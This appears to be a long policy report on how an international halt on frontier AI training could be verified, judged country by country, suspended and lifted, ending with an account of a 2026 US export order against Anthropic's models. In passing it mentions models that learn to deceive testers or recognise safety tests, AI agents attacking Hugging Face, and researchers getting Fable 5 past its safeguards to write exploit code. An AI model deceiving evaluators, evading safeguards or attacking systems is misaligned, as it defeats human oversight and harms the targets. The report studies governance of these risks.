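To find out what a developer was building, outsiders would need to read its research, test unfinished versions of the model and talk to the staff. Even a perfect record of the computation would not show whether a model had learned to deceive its testers. Embedded auditors would work inside the company with something like an employee's access. Companies could admit them now, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to, but evaluators have so far received less access than those promises implied.

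Whistleblowers cost even less, and could reveal a hidden run that no inspector knew to look for. California protects some employees who report serious dangers, and EU whistleblower rules cover breaches of the AI Act. An engineer in China who reported a secret run to a foreign body would risk prosecution for revealing state secrets, so silence from Chinese employees would be weak evidence of compliance. American staff with security clearances would run similar risks if they reported a secret military project.

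### Whether broad access would be enough

Supporters of audits can argue that governments should not wait five years for special hardware. An experienced auditor with broad access could notice an unexplained budget, a missing safety test or a team that suddenly stops answering questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports compulsory audits for every frontier developer. Its director of US policy, Nat Purser, told the Associated Press (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026) that oversight is becoming harder as models become more powerful, which is a reason to begin soon.

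Access that reassures one government may help it spy on another. An article in War on the Rocks, an American site on defence and foreign policy, applies this old arms-control problem to a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China declare every large AI training run in advance. To check that a run stayed below a limit, a monitor might ask how many chips a site had, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they were calculating. The answers would also reveal how quickly a country could assemble computing power in a crisis, which sites did secret work and how its best laboratory organised training.

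The article's main claim is that solving one of these problems can make another worse. Better analysis helps inspectors find a forbidden run, but it also helps them extract secrets from records that looked harmless when collected. A series of simple compliance reports could show how often a laboratory ran experiments, and adding satellite pictures and job advertisements might show when the next model was due. If the two sides then shared less, politicians at home could cite the remaining doubt to demand more inspections.

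The nuclear test ban negotiations show how hard it is to agree on how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and no measurement could settle whether three inspections were enough. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

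These objections are strongest against embedded auditors who report to a rival government, because an inspector, unlike a computer, can't be made to delete what they have learned about how a company trains its models. Auditors from the developer's own country or a close ally would pose less risk, but a rival would have little reason to trust their verdict, as with the national regulators in Trager and colleagues' plan.

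The recording scheme leaks far less. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so a few answers a year could reveal very little by themselves. Inspectors would still learn where the chips were and when the developer had declared a run, and the article is right that this could help a rival. It calls for a system that separates evidence of compliance from other information and lets the inspected country check what inspectors kept, but acknowledges that nobody knows whether such a system could withstand a determined government.

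Broad access for auditors would therefore be enough to check safety at home, and perhaps among allies. It would not convince either the United States or China that the other was observing a halt. That would require the narrower checks, which are not ready. The checks would have to do even more for a country-by-country restart than for the agreement in the article, which would only give warning of large training runs and let both sides keep training.

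### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, though not about inspections. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. Before a November trip to China, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two sides should use it to avoid misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

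Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. In the official Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

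The understanding may reduce the risk of an accident, but it would be extremely hard to check. Harack and colleagues rank detailed rules on AI in weapons among the hardest agreements to verify, even after years of work. An incident channel and shared testing methods would be more useful for a future review. If American and Chinese testers measured dangerous abilities the same way, a judging body would at least have comparable results to discuss.

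Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered the other access to its data centres. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad. Bessent said that the military understanding would not affect the competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

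### The results

Verification access would hold back all four. The EU would be closest to passing, mainly because it has a regulator with legal powers, though it does little of the training that a halt would stop. In the United States, Congress could repair the worst failing on domestic oversight by passing a federal law in one session, if enough politicians wanted it. China would find it easier to show that it could stop a training run than to let foreigners confirm that it had.

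| Jurisdiction | Domestic oversight | AI safeguards | Verification access |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | **Not met.** The federal accord is voluntary, and state laws cannot stop a run | **Partly met.** California requires safety plans, but companies write them and the accord's auditors are not yet due | **Not met.** Companies invite some evaluators; foreign governments have no right to inspect |
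| China | **Partly met.** The government could probably stop a run, but published rules mainly cover public services | **Unknown.** Outsiders cannot confirm security or containment during training | **Not met.** No foreign inspection, and whistleblowers face serious risks |
| European Union | **Partly met.** The Commission can fine developers and remove models from the market, but has no clear power to halt training | **Partly met.** The law requires testing and security, but not approval before a run | **Not met.** The Commission can demand access for itself; other governments cannot |
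| Britain | **Not met.** No frontier AI law, and no regulator that can stop a run | **Partly met.** Skilled public testers depend on developers' cooperation | **Not met.** The institute has no legal right of entry, and foreign inspectors have none either |

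## Who should judge that a country is ready

A state that repaired its laws and opened its data centres to inspectors would still need somebody to confirm that it had done enough. If the judging body cleared a state that was not ready, a company there might train a dangerous model under a regulator that could not stop it. If it refused a state that was ready, other governments would see little reason to reform, and the refused state would have a reason to leave the halt. Most protections against one of these mistakes make the other more likely.

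### Five kinds of judge

The regimes that already judge countries one at a time give the decision to quite different people.

| Judge | Example | What it gets right | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical secretariat | IAEA staff reach the broader conclusion | One method for every state, and no vote for allies or enemies to swing | Staff depend on the access that governments allow, and the nuclear powers stay outside |
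| Governments voting unanimously | EU members admit a new one | No government has to accept a decision it thinks dangerous | One government can hold out for something unrelated |
| Peers by consensus | FATF members decide which countries to list | Reviewers do similar work at home and can recognise empty reforms | Members may fail to agree, as they have over Russia |
| One powerful state | The FAA rates foreign regulators | A clear decision with a penalty that hurts | Nobody of equal weight rates the judge |
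| Elected committee | CITES's Standing Committee cleared ivory buyers | No single veto, and it can act between conferences | The result can depend on who holds the seats that year |

The secretariat looks like the fairest of these. Trager and colleagues cite the political scientist Ranjit Lall to argue that permanent staff who are independent of the members make an organisation more credible and effective. But governments are willing to leave the broader conclusion to the staff because so little depends on it. If a staff finding decided who could train frontier models, governments would fight over who hired the staff.

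Consensus is less strict than unanimity, because a government that dislikes a decision can stay silent instead of voting for it. Small countries often stay silent, and Trager and colleagues note that consensus tends in practice to give powerful states more influence. Majority voting in a committee prevents a single country from vetoing a decision, but a narrow vote can look arbitrary, as when CITES refused China's request to buy ivory on a tied vote and approved it a year later.

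If one powerful state were the judge for AI, it would have to be the United States or China, and each would itself be an applicant. Trager and colleagues consider letting a leading state run its own ratings alongside the international ones, for example if it knew of a danger it did not want to explain to others. They expect this to be controversial and warn that it could make the international certificate less valuable.

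### What the voting rule does

If 15 governments judge a country that is ready, and each independently has a 95% chance of recognising this, the country's chance of unanimous approval is 0.95^15, or about 46%. Under a unanimity rule, even fair and competent judges would therefore refuse a ready country more often than they approved it.

Under a two-thirds rule the applicant needs ten votes. Its chance of getting them is the sum, for every *k* from 10 to 15, of

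C(15, *k*) × 0.95^*k* × 0.05^(15 − *k*)

where C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of 15. The total is about 99.995%, or one wrong refusal in roughly 19,000.

Now suppose that one member is a rival that always votes no. The applicant can never pass under unanimity, but it still passes 99.96% of the time under the two-thirds rule. If the rival has four allies that also always vote no, the applicant's chance falls to 60%, because all ten other members would have to approve. With five such allies, it cannot pass.

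Unanimity is better than a two-thirds rule at stopping a state that is not ready. If such a state has a 30% chance of fooling each member, it would fool all 15 about once in 70 million attempts, and ten or more of them about once in 270. On these figures the two-thirds rule seems a good compromise, since it almost eliminates wrong refusals and lets few unready states through.

Real members would not judge independently, however, because they would mostly read the same inspection report. If they all follow it, and the inspectors wrongly clear 5% of unready states, then 5% get through under any voting rule and with any number of members. A ready state would be more likely to win unanimous approval than if members judged independently, because if the report is right 95% of the time, all members would approve together 95% of the time.

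If ten unready states apply, each with the same 5% chance of being wrongly cleared, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If a single flaw causes all the errors, such as a safety test that new models have learned to recognise, that chance falls to 5%, but all ten states are then wrongly cleared together. The average number of wrong clearances is 0.5 in both cases.

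Which pattern is worse depends on how much harm one mistake could do. If one badly supervised model could cause a catastrophe, a 5% chance of ten mistakes is better than a 40% chance of at least one. If governments can usually recover from a mistake, they should prefer the scattered errors, because reviewers who share a blind spot are unlikely to notice their mistakes.

A second review would help only if different people carried it out by different methods. If two independent reviews each wrongly cleared 5% of unready states, both would clear the same unready state 0.25% of the time, which would reduce the chance of wrongly clearing at least one of ten unready applicants to about 2.5%. Requiring states to pass both reviews would also increase wrong refusals. If each review failed 5% of ready states, nearly 10% of ready states would fail at least one.

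### A new agency with reserved seats

Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the board of their proposed International AI Organization for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, and reassigning them as other countries catch up. They borrow the idea from the IAEA, whose outgoing board identifies the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology.

This design makes the United States and China more likely to join. Neither would want to give power over its own companies to a body in which other states could easily outvote it, and a halt would achieve little if either stayed out. The remaining seats would go to countries that share the danger but train no frontier models, so they would have less reason to favour a particular applicant.

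The main objection is that the reserved seats would go to the applicants themselves. The IAEA's most powerful members could cooperate because they all wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the same governments have conflicting interests in AI, and that too much conflict on the board would stop the organisation from working. A halt would also freeze the ranking, so a country that had been catching up would have no seat and no lawful way to earn one until the others let it restart.

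Chinese writers tend to want a wider membership. Researchers at Beijing institutes wrote most of the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), which calls for a platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly. It objects that only seven of the UN's 193 members took part in all seven major AI governance initiatives, while 118 took part in none. It also criticises rules written by "small cliques". The paper fits with Beijing's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, though it is not a statement of government policy.

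The Chinese and Western proposals differ less than their wording suggests. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-led the Chinese project and was one of Trager's co-authors. Both plans draw on aviation's standards body. The World Internet Conference wants members to be able to suspend hazardous research together in an emergency.

A General Assembly mandate would give the judging body a better claim to speak for everyone a dangerous model could harm. But if the Assembly's members also voted on applicants, countries with no frontier developers would hold most of the votes, and the United States would be unlikely to accept their verdict on its own companies. China might not accept their verdict either if it expected to lose.

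### A network of safety institutes

Governments could start sooner with the AI safety institutes they already have. Belfield would build his International AI Agency out of a network that in 2024 linked the institutes of ten countries and the EU's AI Office. The British and American institutes had already agreed to exchange staff and test a model together. He argues that if all the institutes adopted the same procedure for checking whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, they would in effect have written an international standard.

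The institutes' staff know how to test frontier models, which few diplomats do, and have worked on real ones. No other candidate could assemble a competent review team as quickly.

China was not on Belfield's list. He describes a series of AI summits with two tracks, a large one that included China and a smaller one for America's allies. The network of institutes grew out of the smaller track, so a Chinese applicant would have good reason to doubt its verdict. A French applicant might too, since each institute answers to its own government. The institutes also test models, but a readiness review has to judge laws, inspectors and courts as well.

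Belfield suggests that the institutes could specialise, with one leading on biological dangers and another on understanding how models work internally. This would save money, but if the institute leading on a subject made a mistake, the others would all repeat it, so eleven approvals from such a network might provide little more evidence than one.

### A council of experts

Scientists who don't answer to a government might be harder to pressure when judging whether a country is ready. The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The World Internet Conference wants the panel to help identify and classify frontier risks and to guide efforts to explain AI to the public. Neither role includes deciding which countries may resume training, but the panel is a starting point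 for an expert council that would.

A lot would depend on what governments asked the experts. Finke describes two approaches. A council could estimate the chance of a catastrophe over, say, the next 25 years, with and without the restrictions. Governments might reject the answer, for example because they cared more about unemployment than about AI escaping control. Alternatively, governments could give the council a list of narrower problems, similar to prize problems in mathematics, and ask whether anyone had solved them.

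Narrow questions can mislead too. Finke gives the example of a system that its developers had hardened against misuse. Testers spent a combined 3,000 hours on it without finding a method that drew harmful answers in all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A council that had seen only the first result might have marked that requirement as met.

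The main objection to a council is that experts disagree about what they would have to certify. Finke proposes surveying specialists in the United States and China, and expects that a survey now would find many contradictions and no clear majority. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by five researchers at China's Fudan University, raises the same problem, arguing that there are no common standards for verifying a slowdown and no independent body to do it. A council could help write such standards, but it would be much less qualified to judge whether a country's officials would dare to use their powers against a national champion.

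### The United States and China judging each other

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would have American and Chinese inspectors approve the larger training runs it permits. A readiness review could work similarly, with each country examining the other.

There is a strong case for having the United States and China judge each other. Each has the most to lose if the other cheats, and the best means of finding out. If Chinese inspectors said that American training was safe, few people would accuse them of favouring the United States. There is also a precedent in the main nuclear missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, under which each country checked the other instead of relying on an international agency. They carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years of the 1991 agreement.

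Either country could refuse the other forever. They might also be too generous, because both would like to stay ahead of everyone else. They could agree to overlook each other's failings and restart together while the rest of the world waited. Scher and colleagues would allow the Executive Council to invite other countries to debate and see sensitive information, but those countries would have no vote.

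The World Internet Conference argues that bilateral deals weaken international rules, which suggests that it would not welcome this arrangement even though China would have half the power. The Fudan researchers doubt the precedent. They argue that missiles changed slowly enough for negotiators to keep up, but AI models change within months or weeks, and that no major state wants to limit itself voluntarily.

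### Why a rival would vote no

Any of these bodies would give rivals some influence over each other, and a rival gains from delay even if the applicant is ready. Suppose that holding an applicant back for a year is worth *G* to its rival. Refusal may also drive the applicant out of the halt, with probability *r*, and this would cost the rival *L*. A purely selfish rival votes no whenever

*G* > *r* × *L*

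If *L* is ten times *G*, the rival blocks unless it thinks there is at least a one-in-ten chance that the applicant will leave. A state that wants a fair hearing therefore has a reason to appear willing to leave, which a treaty should not encourage.

Approval also creates a danger if one country qualifies before the other. Suppose that China, about seven months behind the United States, qualified first and its companies then advanced at their old pace. They would catch up with the American companies after about seven months and then pull ahead. If the United States qualified a year before China, its lead could grow to as much as 19 months, although some of its methods would leak. Either government would find it hard to keep its own companies idle while the other country's advanced.

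A country might find it fairly easy to leave the treaty. Finke assumes that a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation, because other states could do little to stop it. The treaty might also let members withdraw over extraordinary events, and a rival's early restart would be a plausible excuse. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after arguing that the treaty stopped it from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states.

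These are serious problems, but rivals cannot always block a country. Pakistan came off FATF's grey list despite India's reported efforts to keep it there. It had finished a public list of actions, so a further refusal would have been hard to explain. Governments that had agreed to a halt would also presumably believe that careless training was dangerous, and some might value a rival's good behaviour enough to reward it. But Pakistan's removal from the list did not threaten India's place in the world, as a rival's return to frontier training could. The problems are therefore least serious for countries far behind the frontier and most serious for the United States and China.

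### Making a refusal harder

One reply is to have technical staff publish what they found on each of the three tests, and then have governments decide whether to accept the remaining risk. As in the EU, it would be easy to spot a rival government that refused a state the staff had passed.

Publicity alone did not move Greece or Bulgaria, so the voting rule would matter as well. The finding could take effect automatically unless two-thirds of members rejected it. In a body of 15, an applicant would need the support of only six members. This rule would also make a mistaken finding much harder to stop, so it would suit a body with a good record better than a new one. Scher and colleagues chose the reverse for their technical body. Its director-general can change the limits on training immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and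 any member can block approval.

Governments would then try to control the staff. In that draft, the Council appoints the director-general for four years, can renew the appointment once, and can recall the director-general at any time. A director-general who hoped for a second term would think carefully before finding that the United States or China was not ready. A single longer term, with dismissal only for misconduct, would make the director-general less vulnerable to pressure.

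The rules could also require members to publish their reasons for refusing a country and defend them on appeal. The World Internet Conference proposes public hearings on major decisions and binding arbitration of disputes, though not specifically for this purpose. The reasons would be most useful if members had to name a test the applicant had failed. A rival could still claim to have secret intelligence about a hidden data centre, so arbitrators would need a way to examine that intelligence in private.

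Appeals take time, and delay is often all that a rival wants. If a case lasted nine months, a refusal with no merit would delay the applicant by more than the whole American lead over China. The arbitrators would need a short deadline, perhaps 60 days. Rivals should be able to appeal against a pass too, but then someone must decide whether training can begin before the ruling. Waiting is safer, because nobody can take back a finished model, but it would let any member delay a rival's training by 60 days by filing a weak appeal.

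### Sharing the benefits

Countries still under the halt might be more patient if they gained something from the first restart. Belfield would require his agency to spread the benefits of AI as well as prevent its dangers, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. Newly qualified states could offer cheap access to their models, a share of the revenue or help with building a regulator. The World Internet Conference asks for similar support through development funds and technology transfer, and suggests relieving the debts of countries that meet agreed targets.

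This would probably satisfy many smaller countries, which do not expect to train frontier models. It would do less to satisfy a rival, because the advantage a rival fears is partly military, and no government would share that part. Sharing the weights themselves would give a frontier model to states that had not yet shown they could protect it.

A promise of access is also easy to break. According to Fudan University's account of Anthropic's proposals, the US Commerce Department ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to cut off everyone who was not American, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models three days earlier, and it withdrew both from all customers. A government that had accepted access to American models as compensation for waiting would have suddenly lost it.

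Engineers may eventually be able to make such promises harder to break. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building enforcement of agreed rules into AI chips, and suggests requiring several major states to approve every rule. Smaller states could then put more trust in a powerful state's promises about how it would use its AI. According to the paper, however, a comprehensive agreement is very unlikely unless major states become convinced they need one. The hardware would also have to be in place before the first country resumed training.

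### Qualifying in pairs

The United States and China could instead qualify only together. Neither would gain a head start, and each would have a reason to want the other's regulator to succeed. This would address their rivalry more directly than any appeal procedure could.

It also brings back part of the problem that separate qualification was supposed to solve. Suppose each country has an even chance of becoming ready in any given year. One country alone would wait two years on average. A pair would wait about two years and eight months, because both must wait for the slower one. Moldova faced this problem when the EU tied Moldova's application to Ukraine's.

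Reviewers would also face pressure, since failing one country would punish the other too. They might pass a country whose readiness they doubted to avoid a dispute with two great powers at once. A third party, such as the technical staff of a new agency, would therefore have to write the findings for both countries, and other members would need a vote on the result.

Smaller states could still qualify individually, by a two-thirds vote. To keep American and Chinese developers from moving there, each qualification would have to cover only the state's own companies until the United States and China had both qualified.

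## How a qualification is suspended or withdrawn

After a state passes its readiness review, its best inspectors might leave, a company might lose control of a model, or the government might start an undeclared training run. Other governments would accept the state's restart more readily if somebody could stop its training again in time. Writers on AI agreements have said more about catching violations than about how to respond to them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the technical measures in eight enforcement proposals but leaves out the institutions that would settle disputes and punish violators.

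### Matching the penalty to the failure

A state could lose all or part of its qualification in four main ways. The status could lapse on a fixed date unless the judging body renewed it, as the IAEA's broader conclusion does. A listed event could trigger an automatic suspension, with no vote. Members could vote to suspend the state after looking at the evidence, as EU governments do when they withhold money. Or the judging body could downgrade the state but let it keep part of what it had, much as countries in the FAA's Category 2 keep their existing flights.

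| Failure | First step | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Refused inspection | Automatic suspension until inspectors get in | Revocation if the refusal lasts, say, 30 days |
| Serious incident | Automatic stop to the affected developer's runs | Downgrade of the state if its regulator reacted badly |
| Undeclared run | Short suspension on the inspectors' evidence | A vote on revocation |
| Weakened regulator | Downgrade, with a deadline for repairs | Lapse at the next renewal |

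Automatic suspension works best for a refused inspection because there is little room to dispute whether inspectors got into the building on time. The state can end its suspension by letting them in. If the members had to vote first, the state's allies could use the debate to give it more time.

The same rule would be harmful after an accident, because suspending the whole country for every serious incident would give companies and regulators a strong reason to hide incidents. Stopping only the affected developer would give them less reason to hide them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, for example, this narrower rule would have stopped OpenAI's runs and left other American companies alone. The country's own status would be at risk only if its regulator had ignored or concealed the incident.

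The right response to an undeclared training run depends on who hid it. If a company hid the run and the national regulator found and reported it, domestic oversight worked, and penalizing the state would discourage future reports. Revocation is the natural response if the government itself hid the run, because every other declaration it has made is then in doubt. Inspectors may not know at first who hid the run, so a short suspension would give them time to find out.

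A regulator usually weakens gradually. A government might leave posts empty for two years, replace the director with a friend of the largest developer and then cut the budget, and no single step would look bad enough to prompt a vote on the country's qualification. A fixed renewal date helps because the state has to show that its regulator still works, even if nobody has organised a majority against it.

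### How long a forbidden run takes

A training run of *C* FLOP on *N* chips, each sustaining *r* useful operations a second, takes

*C* / (*N* × *r*) seconds

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and each sustains 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP a second. That is about a third of the speed in the earlier examples, because real chips spend a lot of time waiting for data. Together the chips perform 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second. The table also shows a developer with 10,000 chips.

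| Size of run | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 8 hours | 3.3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 days | 33 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 33 days | 331 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 331 days | 9 years |

To stop a run, other governments have to detect it, decide what to do and enforce the decision before it ends. ICAO's procedure for dangerous failings in aviation takes about 120 days from an auditor's warning to a public red flag. In that time the larger developer could complete more than a third of a run of 10^27 FLOP, or finish more than 350 runs of 10^24 FLOP. Even the 24 hours' notice for challenge inspections in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would be long enough to finish three of the smaller runs.

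Yearly reviews do worse. If reviewers visit on one day each year and a run could start at any time, the visit has a 91% chance of falling during a 331-day run, but only about a 45% chance of falling in its first half. The chance that it falls during the eight-hour run is about one in 1,100.

Stopping a run near its end achieves little, because developers save copies of a model as they train it. A developer that had to stop a 331-day run after 300 days would still have a model trained with about 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

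For the largest runs, governments would have time to respond if they noticed early. The trigger would need to be something that happens at the beginning, such as an unexplained change in what a cluster is doing or a broken seal on a recording device. For small forbidden runs, no committee could act fast enough, so controls would have to be in place before the run began. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) compares this kind of enforcement to employers withholding tax from wages, rather than the tax office chasing unpaid tax later. Inspectors would need permanent staff or equipment at each large site, because a visit they had to request would come too late.

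Standing access also affects who bears the burden of proof. If the recording equipment at the larger site failed for six hours, the chips could perform about 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP, three-quarters of a 10^24 FLOP run. Inspectors could not show that anyone used the gap to cheat, but the operator has job records, electricity readings and the chips themselves, so it is reasonable to make the operator explain. The rules could keep that site switched off until it does. Suspending the whole country would be excessive, since equipment also fails by accident. A country with 50 large sites, each with one such failure every two years, would face 25 suspensions a year.

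None of this helps much with a site that inspectors do not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site that size could finish a 10^24 run in a few days but would need most of a year for a 10^26 run. The research group Epoch AI has identified data centres holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. It looked only for large sites, so a full search by governments would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect that, as forbidden runs get smaller, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

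The times also shrink as companies install more chips. If a developer's computing power doubled every six months, the 331-day run would take about 83 days a year later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a halt between two rival countries. In its model, a country six months behind the leader would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the halt. Two years into the halt, it would need only 5.74 months, because its data centres would have kept growing.

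The shorter the warning, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months for a voluntary agreement to hold. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and at twice the cost it could never start. These dates depend on what Gan assumed each government would gain and lose, so they are not forecasts. But it seems likely that any halt that lets chip stocks grow would need more monitoring over time. A 60-day limit for responding to a violation might be adequate in the first year and far too slow in the third.

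### What revocation leaves behind

Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, from the danger of using an existing one. Revoking a state's qualification ends only the first danger, because finished models could still help the state's engineers, hackers or weapons designers.

The state would also keep its know-how, because researchers who had worked out how to train a large model efficiently could still explain the method to colleagues or take it to a job abroad. Foreign companies would already have learned some of it. In Gan's model, the country behind initially gets about 81% of its progress from the leader's advances. That figure is based on assumptions about how quickly the country could catch up, not on measurements.

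The judging body could try to limit the damage in several ways:

- *Sealing the weights.* The company would encrypt its models with two keys, one held by inspectors, so that neither could open the files alone. This would protect against later theft. But inspectors could not prove that no other copy existed. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill about one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone.
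- *Stopping deployment.* The company would close the model to customers. This can take less than a day, but it does not stop the company or its government from using the model privately, and nobody can recall weights that the company has published.
- *Withholding chips.* Suppliers would stop delivering new ones. The state would keep those it had, and a large country might learn to make more. Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* points out that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was making advanced chips for a Huawei phone within a year of tighter American export controls.
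- *Joint control keys.* Chips would work only with a licence that several governments had to sign, and would stop when it ran out. Suspension would then need no raid on a data centre, because the other governments could simply not sign the next licence.

Joint keys look the most promising for stopping new runs. The licence would have to limit operations as well as days, since even a one-week licence would be enough for 21 runs of 10^24 FLOP on the larger cluster. The keys would also let one unfriendly government switch off another's data centres, including those that run hospital software, unless the rules required several refusals. The licence would have no effect on older chips without the necessary security features. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest monitoring some of these chips from outside, through their power use and network traffic, but say it is unclear whether this would work for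 every chip.

As a last resort, inspectors could require the operator to cut the power and then check that the chips stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable once a country has gathered its chips into monitored buildings. However, their analysis covers only technical feasibility, and the suspended government would still have to let the inspectors stay.

A government that had expelled the inspectors would face a different threat, that other countries would restart their own training. In Gan's model, this threat deters cheating when the other country finds out in time. It would probably be weaker in a country-by-country scheme, because the states still waiting would have idle research teams and the suspended state would have newer models. Carrying it out would also end the halt. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) asks which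 type of agreement would least increase the first violator's chance of winning the race. By that standard, a newly qualified state should start with modest runs and get permission for larger ones in steps, so that it never has a very large lead to exploit.

### Keeping every state a set time away

A proposal published in September 2026 bases what governments can safely allow on how long they need to react. It borrows the idea of *breakout time* from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. An AI version would limit permitted models and chips so that a skilled, well-funded team that broke the rules would still need a set amount of time to build a forbidden model, such as one that could improve itself without human help or help someone carry out a biological attack.

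The proposal suggests a breakout time of at least two to three years because AI progress is hard to predict. A limit meant to provide three years might provide only one, which could still be enough for governments to act, but a limit meant to provide one year might provide only four months.

Overseers could adjust either models or chips. A state with a stronger model and fewer chips might be as far from the forbidden level as a state with a weaker model and more chips. If somebody published a much better training method, every state would suddenly be closer to that level. The overseers could then cut the number of chips each company is allowed to hold, or order companies to destroy the weights of their newest models.

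The idea addresses a weakness of fixed compute thresholds, which stay the same while the warning time shrinks. But the proposal's target of a three-year breakout time is hard to reach by its own estimates. It estimates that a fully self-improving system is one to two years away at current rates, and that freely downloadable models are six to eight months behind the best private ones. Destroying private weights cannot set developers back further than the downloadable models, which would leave them about 18 to 32 months from such a system. Reaching three years would therefore also require strict limits on chips.

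Somebody would also have to estimate the time. Nuclear experts can calculate roughly how long a given number of centrifuges would take to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. An AI estimate would depend on training methods that companies keep secret and on how much the latest models speed up research, which experts disagree about. A state near the limit would argue for a longer estimate, and its rivals for a shorter one.

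Qualification makes this harder because it is meant to let a state move closer to the frontier. If every state had to stay two years away from a forbidden model, the first to qualify might use up its allowance with one or two training runs. The minimum could still be a useful trigger for a downgrade. A state whose estimated time fell below it would have to give up chips or stop larger runs until the estimate rose again, even if it had broken no rule. The Iranian precedent also shows the political risk, since the United States left that deal in 2018 while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits.

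### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The American order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 resembled an emergency suspension, but of a company rather than a country. Both were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group working on cyber defence.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule also applied inside the United States, even to Anthropic's own foreign staff, but not to lawful permanent residents.

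The letter contained no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic later gave its account of the cause in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models, including some from competitors, could do the same. Anthropic was hardly neutral, because it had lost customers over the claim it was testing. But if it was right, the government had suspended one company's product over an ability that competitors' models already had.

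Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) reported that he denied the letter was based on a phone call and said the government made its own assessment of the risks.

The Commerce Department restored access in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic could also use it again. The department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

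By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said it blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Government testers examined the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that calming officials' fears about people getting past the safeguards was the key to ending the controls.

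The order shows how quickly a government can stop deployment when the company cooperates and is within its reach. Anthropic could still train models and kept the weights. The order also affected other companies. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners, and Kessler told Congress that developers now knew what tools his bureau had.

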